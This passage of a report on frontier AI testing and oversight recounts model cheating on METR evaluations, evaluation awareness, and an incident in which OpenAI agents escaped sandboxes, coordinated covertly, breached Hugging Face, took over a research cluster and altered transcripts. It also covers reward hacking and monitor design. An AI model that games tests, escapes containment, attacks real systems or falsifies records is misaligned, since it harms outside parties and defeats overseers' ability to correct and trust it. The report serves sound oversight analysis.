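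This is good evidence that a test result can take priority over a launch date. It is less informative about the published framework, whose systematic tests cover what models can do in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Exceeding one's authority concerns what a model tends to do, and Coggins and colleagues found that the framework included only research, without systematic evaluation, on models that go rogue. OpenAI had been tightening its alignment requirements since an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's leadership can overrule a safety recommendation, and the same discretion let it stop a model for a reason that the 2025 thresholds didn't clearly cover.

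OpenAI had already accepted other delays. In August it stopped work on training runs that fell short of its new requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that the work would not resume until the runs complied. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A competitor that skips the monitoring avoids that overhead, and Anthropic cited this kind of competitive pressure when it dropped its pledge.

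OpenAI has since proposed that leading developers share this burden of proof. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it wants every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious ones don't lose out commercially. They would first have to prove that people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. For this to work, the developers would need to agree beforehand on the thresholds and on who judges the proof.

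## Models that recognise, game or escape their tests

Any proof that people can monitor a model has to come largely from tests, and a capable model can spoil a test by recognising it and behaving differently, cheating on it, or escaping the test environment. Training that rewards high scores can be enough to produce these behaviours, even in a model without hostile aims.

### Behaving differently in a test

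Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of propensity. Suppose evaluators leave a stranger's password where a model can find it. If the model works out that the stranger doesn't exist, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with a real password.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Training can therefore make a model more alert to tests, though one run doesn't show how often this happens.

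In a hypothetical example of this distortion, a model breaks a rule in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 4.9%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure about 4%, which is still a usable estimate. If it recognises 90%, they will measure 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate.

Evaluators usually check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs that it knows it is being tested. They can discard the runs in which the model mentions a test, but this would miss the cases that matter most, in which the model recognises the test without saying so in its reasoning. Awareness of the test could also make a model look worse than it is, if it takes risks because it assumes nothing in the test is real.

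Models can infer details about a test from the environment it runs in. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment for tests. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. This shows that the agent could recognise a test, but not that it behaved better because of it. METR (2026) also observed "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment, but did not report how often these occurred.

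### Three time horizons for one model

When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

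| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's normal rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | None reported |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% (three out of seven) if evaluators discard the attempts where it cheated. The model exceeds the 50% success rate that defines a time horizon only if cheating counts as success.

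Each convention for scoring an attempt in which the model cheated has a defect. Scoring it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Scoring it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show, although finding and exploiting a bug is also a skill, and a worrying one. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

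The choice affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, it would be far ahead of both.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing ones. This inference is reasonable, but it is weakest when a model breaks the trend, which is the case that would matter most.

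Cheating extends beyond one model and one set of tasks. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR says that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so two evaluators might measure different rates for the same model.

OpenAI has since suggested a measure that leaves less room for this. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, it wants developers to use perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a shared benchmark of capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

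perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. The model takes no actions during the measurement, so it has no environment to exploit, but it may have seen the text in training. Like training compute, perplexity also doesn't distinguish one dangerous ability from another.

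GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI noticed and told METR. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

According to METR, whether an improved test result counts in a model's favour depends on why it improved. Better training and better concealment could produce the same clean test results. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, and METR considers this impossible in a traditional test shortly before release.

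### The Hugging Face incident

A few weeks after METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol and a second OpenAI model escaped from a test. The second model, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, was responsible for most of what followed.

The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the most the models could do. The agents worked in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet.

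Of the tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible. Agents given such tasks rarely gave up. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other came from these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)).

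The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Left notes for each other in the shared service when files they needed were missing | Training continued |
| Late May | Reached the internet | One team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the shared service | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
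| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the break-in, applied fixes and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Built a new message board, regained internet access and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | Testing continued |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Testing continued |
| 13–19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | On 17 July, asked Hugging Face whether its breach affected OpenAI's data |
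| 19–21 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut the test down | Followed up an alert, connected it to Hugging Face and disclosed the incident |

Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own. It published a disclosure on 16 July and reported the intrusion to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

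Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join the attack.

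Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents then looked for a way to fool this second check. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to look for records that would show how the scorer worked.

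OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so the agents could have submitted the flag they already had. The attack did not improve their scores. Recognising that they were being tested had led the agents to a wrong theory of how the test worked, and acting on it caused far more harm than the original cheating.

The agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.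 A test that puts one agent alone in a sandbox would miss this kind of pressure. It would also underestimate what the agents could do, since Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached several goals that no single agent could have achieved.

The two accounts differ on whether the agents managed to falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the alterations they saw were small, but they could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, or if OpenAI didn't observe the same alterations. Evaluators need transcripts they can trust to distinguish honest successes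 from faked ones.

The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators say such agents are often unreliable.

### Warnings in training

OpenAI later searched its training records for the origins of the behaviour. In a run that contributed to the internal model, attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data with each other, had also increased. Training had sometimes rewarded this conduct. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward.

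This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developers didn't intend. A developer who saw only the final score would count this as a success. OpenAI already used other models to read the chains of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but these monitors didn't cover the ExploitGym runs.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, which are different failures. In late May one team saw agents using the message board, but the people who led the response in July didn't know about the board or understand its importance. Better communication might have fixed that. On 27 June, however, responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, and the on-call staff still advised that the test could continue. A capability test result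 would not have helped them, because they lacked a rule for when to stop a test.

### Other tests that went wrong

Several leading AI companies said over the summer that their models had escaped testing environments, according to a CyberScoop report cited by The Vanguard USA. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases companies admitted after the Hugging Face breach. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The alleged total depends on what counts as an incident.

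Government evaluators have had the same problem. During a routine cyber evaluation, AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its follow-up in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software or services that other people rely on. AISI has since changed the security of its test environment and says that work remains. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Discovering this behaviour in a simulation is much safer, provided that the model can't reach real systems.

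### Checks before and during training

Many safety frameworks put most of their checks just before release. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards before deployment once a model reached High capability, but required them during development only at the next level, Critical. Google DeepMind's review of misuse risks also happens only before an external release. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack had no planned release, so it would never have gone through a release review.

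Moving the same tests earlier doesn't fully solve this. A developer needs to know what a model can do before choosing how tightly to contain it, but has to run the model, preferably without its safeguards, to find out. The developer may therefore already need strict containment while running the test that would justify it. The cautious solution is to base containment on a forecast of the model's abilities and relax it only if the tests turn out well.

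OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) or in an evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

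This rule reverses the burden that applied on 27 June. The alert that day was genuine, so a similar one should now lead to a pause if it is classed as severe, whatever the on-call staff think of the danger. The classification becomes the important decision, because staff can still let a test continue if nobody classes the alert as severe.

In September, OpenAI went further, arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating rules and the investigation of earlier incidents. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

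The staged process that OpenAI described in November uses different protections at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes, and the Chinese technology site ITHome reports that training environments for frontier models no longer have a live internet connection. Once employees use a model for their own work, they may give it access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code. Isolation offers less protection at this stage, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. Protections against misuse by the public come in the final stage.

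On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating what the government calls "super intelligence" agents. The National Law Review's summary defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight, and a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. By these definitions, the failed attempt to get online on 8 May could have been a near-miss. The agents' takeover of the shared service on 26 June, more than two weeks before they reached Hugging Face, would probably have been a control incident.

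The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that the operator or an adversary directed, such as those prompted by malicious text planted for an agent to read. It is unclear whether the word covers the agent that resumed its attack after another agent posted "GO", because that agent was following an instruction, but one that came from neither OpenAI nor an outside attacker.

Under these practices, senior leaders should see a structured risk assessment before a run and allow the run only if they are satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs. Operators should give agents only the access they need and assume that the agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. They should also treat the monitors as targets, because a model's output might contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. The Vanguard USA adds that the agencies recommend outside auditors for the control,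 monitoring and detection procedures.

The advice on restarting after an incident is to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught it, for instance by replaying what the agents did, and to confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about when it resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found another route to the internet the next day. A replay alone might have missed that route. Working monitors and a tested shutdown procedure would have given OpenAI a second chance to stop the agents.

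Recovery should also avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. If a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, the model might cheat less, or it might keep cheating without mentioning it. For this reason, METR considers OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought a good safety practice.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October, sets out the technical practices AISI considers most urgent and how it will develop them with industry and others. Standards for safe training are therefore less developed than those for automated question sets, on which an international network has already published detailed advice.

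### Evidence that the new checks work

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitoring better at detecting this particular kind of behaviour, so the monitors should do well on this incident.

OpenAI also created a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. That is a large effect for an easy change, but OpenAI runs so many agents that some could still compromise infrastructure. For example, one agent was enough to start the message board, and a hundredfold reduction in the 1,200 agents on it would have left about 12.

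The best evidence so far comes from a second escape on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI says a monitor caught it. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. Network isolation had failed again, two months after the July incident, but this time detection worked and nobody reported a breach on the scale of the one at Hugging Face. This is a single case, reported by the company whose controls were involved, and it can't be used to estimate how many escapes the monitors have missed.

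OpenAI has since introduced a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output across its research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider reports that Control Room must authorise each task before the model produces an answer, and that frontier research models stop if Control Room fails. This removes one source of delay, but a monitor or a person must still recognise the problem before the 35 seconds begin. In July, the agents had internet access for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to stop them.

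Independent evidence on the monitors is limited. AISI has attacked leading companies' internal monitors to find weaknesses, and reported early lessons and open problems in July. Apollo Research is now examining OpenAI's systems from the inside. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi, says a team of six will spend four months assessing whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo has not yet published its two planned reports.

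## Who checks the developer's evidence

Most of the evidence that OpenAI's new monitors work comes from OpenAI, which chose the tests, ran them and decided what to publish. System cards have the same weakness. A regulator should discount such evidence even if everyone at the company is honest, because the developer's choices affect the result.

Take the choice of test. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a certain test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. (All these numbers are invented.) If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

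(0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.05, or 5%

Now suppose the developer has five such tests, which miss dangers independently, and publishes only the most favourable result. A dangerous model has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least one test, and a safe model almost certainly passes one. A published pass should then lower the regulator's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 14%. A team that keeps adjusting a test until the results look plausible makes a similar selection, though few companies would knowingly hide four bad results.

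The developer also decides how much effort to put into the test. The memory-flaw tests on GPT-4 Turbo showed that weak tools can hide most of a model's ability, so a company that stops early spends less and gets a more reassuring score. The developer sets the cut-off too, and Google DeepMind's framework lets the company raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it.

Finally, the developer chooses the wording of its public report. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.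 The public wording would fit a figure of 1.3 as well as 1.97. The difference matters because a doubling in the speed of AI progress is one of the conditions under which Anthropic's remaining promises to delay can apply.

### What an outsider needs

An outsider who wants to check a claim needs a version of the model suited to that claim. When the public version refuses a request, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer, but a version without safeguards can't show whether the safeguards work. Outside testers of OpenAI's models in biology and cybersecurity have had both versions, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Several organisations could also read the models' chain of thought, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. By default, OpenAI gives testers the version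 it intends to release, and it provides deeper access when it considers this necessary.

Time limits what testers can do with their access. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the UK institute's first year of testing, describes three tiers:

- **Automated tests** take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- **Manual work**, such as tailored elicitation and some red-teaming, takes another one to two weeks.
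- **Full red-teaming**, sometimes with a human uplift study, can take several weeks.

The institute moves up a tier only when the one below produces a worrying or surprising result. This saves effort, but if the quick tests miss a danger, nobody runs the slower tests that might have found it. The institute calls the reliability of the lower tiers an open scientific question. A developer who gives testers only one week in effect limits them to the first tier.

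Testers also need logs, because they can't tell from a score whether a model solved a task, guessed the answer or cheated. They need to know the developer's methods too, especially when they can't repeat the work. For example, before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, it trained the model further to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few organisations outside the large AI companies could do this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results. Their recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, which helps readers judge how seriously it took its reviewers.

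Testers' freedom to publish has been more limited. According to contract excerpts in OpenAI's 2025 post, testers needed written approval before publishing any research, and they had to treat the outputs of unreleased models, their own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers, including METR and Apollo Research, have published reports after such a review. But even if a company never abuses its right of approval, when a tester doesn't report a problem, readers can't tell whether it found none or wasn't allowed to mention one.

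Money is another source of pressure. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It relies on donations and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. An evaluator with its own funding can risk displeasing a developer once, but it still needs the developer's permission to examine the next model before release.

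### What each check can establish

| Check | What the outsider needs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the system card | The published document | Whether the conclusion follows from the reported evidence | Whether the evidence is accurate and complete |
| Rerunning the developer's tests | The tests, settings and model version | Whether the reported scores are right | Whether the tests measure the danger |
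| Testing independently before release | Early access, with and without safeguards | Whether other methods reveal something the developer missed | Whether still other methods would reveal more |
| Auditing against the framework | Internal records, staff and private risk assessments | Whether the company did what it promised | Whether its promises are adequate |

Reading a system card takes little effort and can be an effective check if the card contains enough detail. Suppose a card reports that a model "scored below the expert baseline" in virology, which is almost worthless by itself. If the card adds that the model answered 60% of 50 questions correctly and that experts averaged 65%, a reader can calculate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74% for the model. The interval includes the experts' average, so the evidence doesn't establish that the model is worse than they are. To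 judge the claim, the reader would also need to know whether the safeguards were on, what tools and how many attempts the model had, who the experts were, and what score the company had decided in advance would be too high.

A card should also describe the conditions under which outsiders worked. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for this, AEF-1. Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models, plans to follow it in its report on OpenAI.

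Rerunning a developer's tests catches arithmetic mistakes and faulty graders, but it reproduces any flaw in the tests themselves. Anyone who had rerun the memory-flaw tests with the original tools would have got the same misleadingly low score. An independent team brings its own tests and its own view of which dangers matter, and a state institute can also use government knowledge of national security threats. But the UK institute wrote in its early account that the science was not mature enough for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

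Tests of the finished model also come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. The danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alert. A perfect test of GPT-5.6 Sol on release day wouldn't have revealed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

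METR has tried to address this by assessing companies rather than individual models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and information about how they monitored the AI systems their staff used. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release anything.

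### An audit that disagreed with the company

The clearest public example of the fourth kind of check is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR read the private version of the August report, along with extensive internal data. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

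METR therefore accepted the company's conclusion about risk but doubted how the company interpreted its own threshold. The disagreement matters because a framework attaches duties to thresholds. Someone who checked only whether the models were safe would have missed it, and no one could have found it from the public report alone.

METR published a second report on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

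Outsiders can't check how much AI contributed to the twofold speedup in progress. If more staff and computing power alone would have made progress 1.25 times as fast, AI would account for the remaining factor of 1.6, because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. If they would have made it 1.6 times as fast, AI would account for only 1.25. The two cases have very different implications for how quickly AI might come to drive its own development. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. METR was at least able to disclose that there were redactions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

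### The UK institute's access in autumn 2026

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, so it can easily lose this access. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

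On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from the UK's AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

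The official's reason makes some sense, since defenders benefit from a head start. But a delay of a few weeks can mean that a model is tested after its release instead of before. AISI can use a publicly sold model like any other customer, but only with the safeguards on. It couldn't do this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic gave the model only to approved partners. METR, by contrast, had worked with Anthropic on an evaluation of Opus 5.5, which it published on launch day.

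The US government soon reversed its request, and American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The same month, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so his statement does not show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan is confident about the current arrangement but concedes that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI doesn't depend on developers for funding, but a foreign government can interrupt its access to models with a request that has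 no legal force in Britain.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which a company would "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC reported, in an article reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, that nobody had settled who would pay these evaluators, what they would see or to whom they would report. The accord commits companies to less than the two chief executives promised, since a company could partner with an auditor without giving it an employee's access.

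Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights and much wider access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and Anthropic may give it wider access afterwards.

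OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to technical assistance than to an outside check.

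The terms differ considerably between the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and a large number of transcripts |
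| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

Transluce gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends and decides on each request for more access. The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, so the public would not learn what Transluce found about a model like the internal one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. However, the unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can raise disputes with that committee directly.

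Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an examination of four claims, including that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. The examination follows the design in Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. Such claims are easier to check than vague assurances, but the result still depends on access. Although a single clear attempt would disprove the claim about internal use, finding none would support it only for the models and periods that OpenAI had agreed to open to evaluators.

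Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction guards against rumours, but it also protects the company when an employee is the only source.

Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, but these would help only if employees trusted the company not to punish them.

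Zvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's description of its access supports that conclusion. The programme could still satisfy the accord, and OpenAI presents it as part of its commitments under the accord. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Anthropic's other evaluators raise a different doubt, about their commercial ties to the company. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It will pay the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will do the work. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points to an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued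 against this kind of commercial tie. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could lose the partnership if it publishes something embarrassing.

### The case against wider access

Each additional person with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another way they could reach it, and a version without safeguards would be especially valuable to steal. Evaluators are attractive targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's infrastructure, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

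Companies can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on company premises. Anthropic gives the METR team company hardware and office space, and OpenAI will supply devices to Transluce. Because the evaluators then work on equipment the company controls, the right to use some of their own tools is important, and Transluce negotiated that right.

The objection about intellectual property is harder to dismiss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that its redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing exactly what is speeding up the company's research would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the danger METR is worried about. This is plausible, and would apply even if Anthropic didn't care about profit. But Anthropic decides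 what to redact and, as McCandlish acknowledges, also has a commercial interest in the redactions, so readers can't separate the safety motive from the commercial one.

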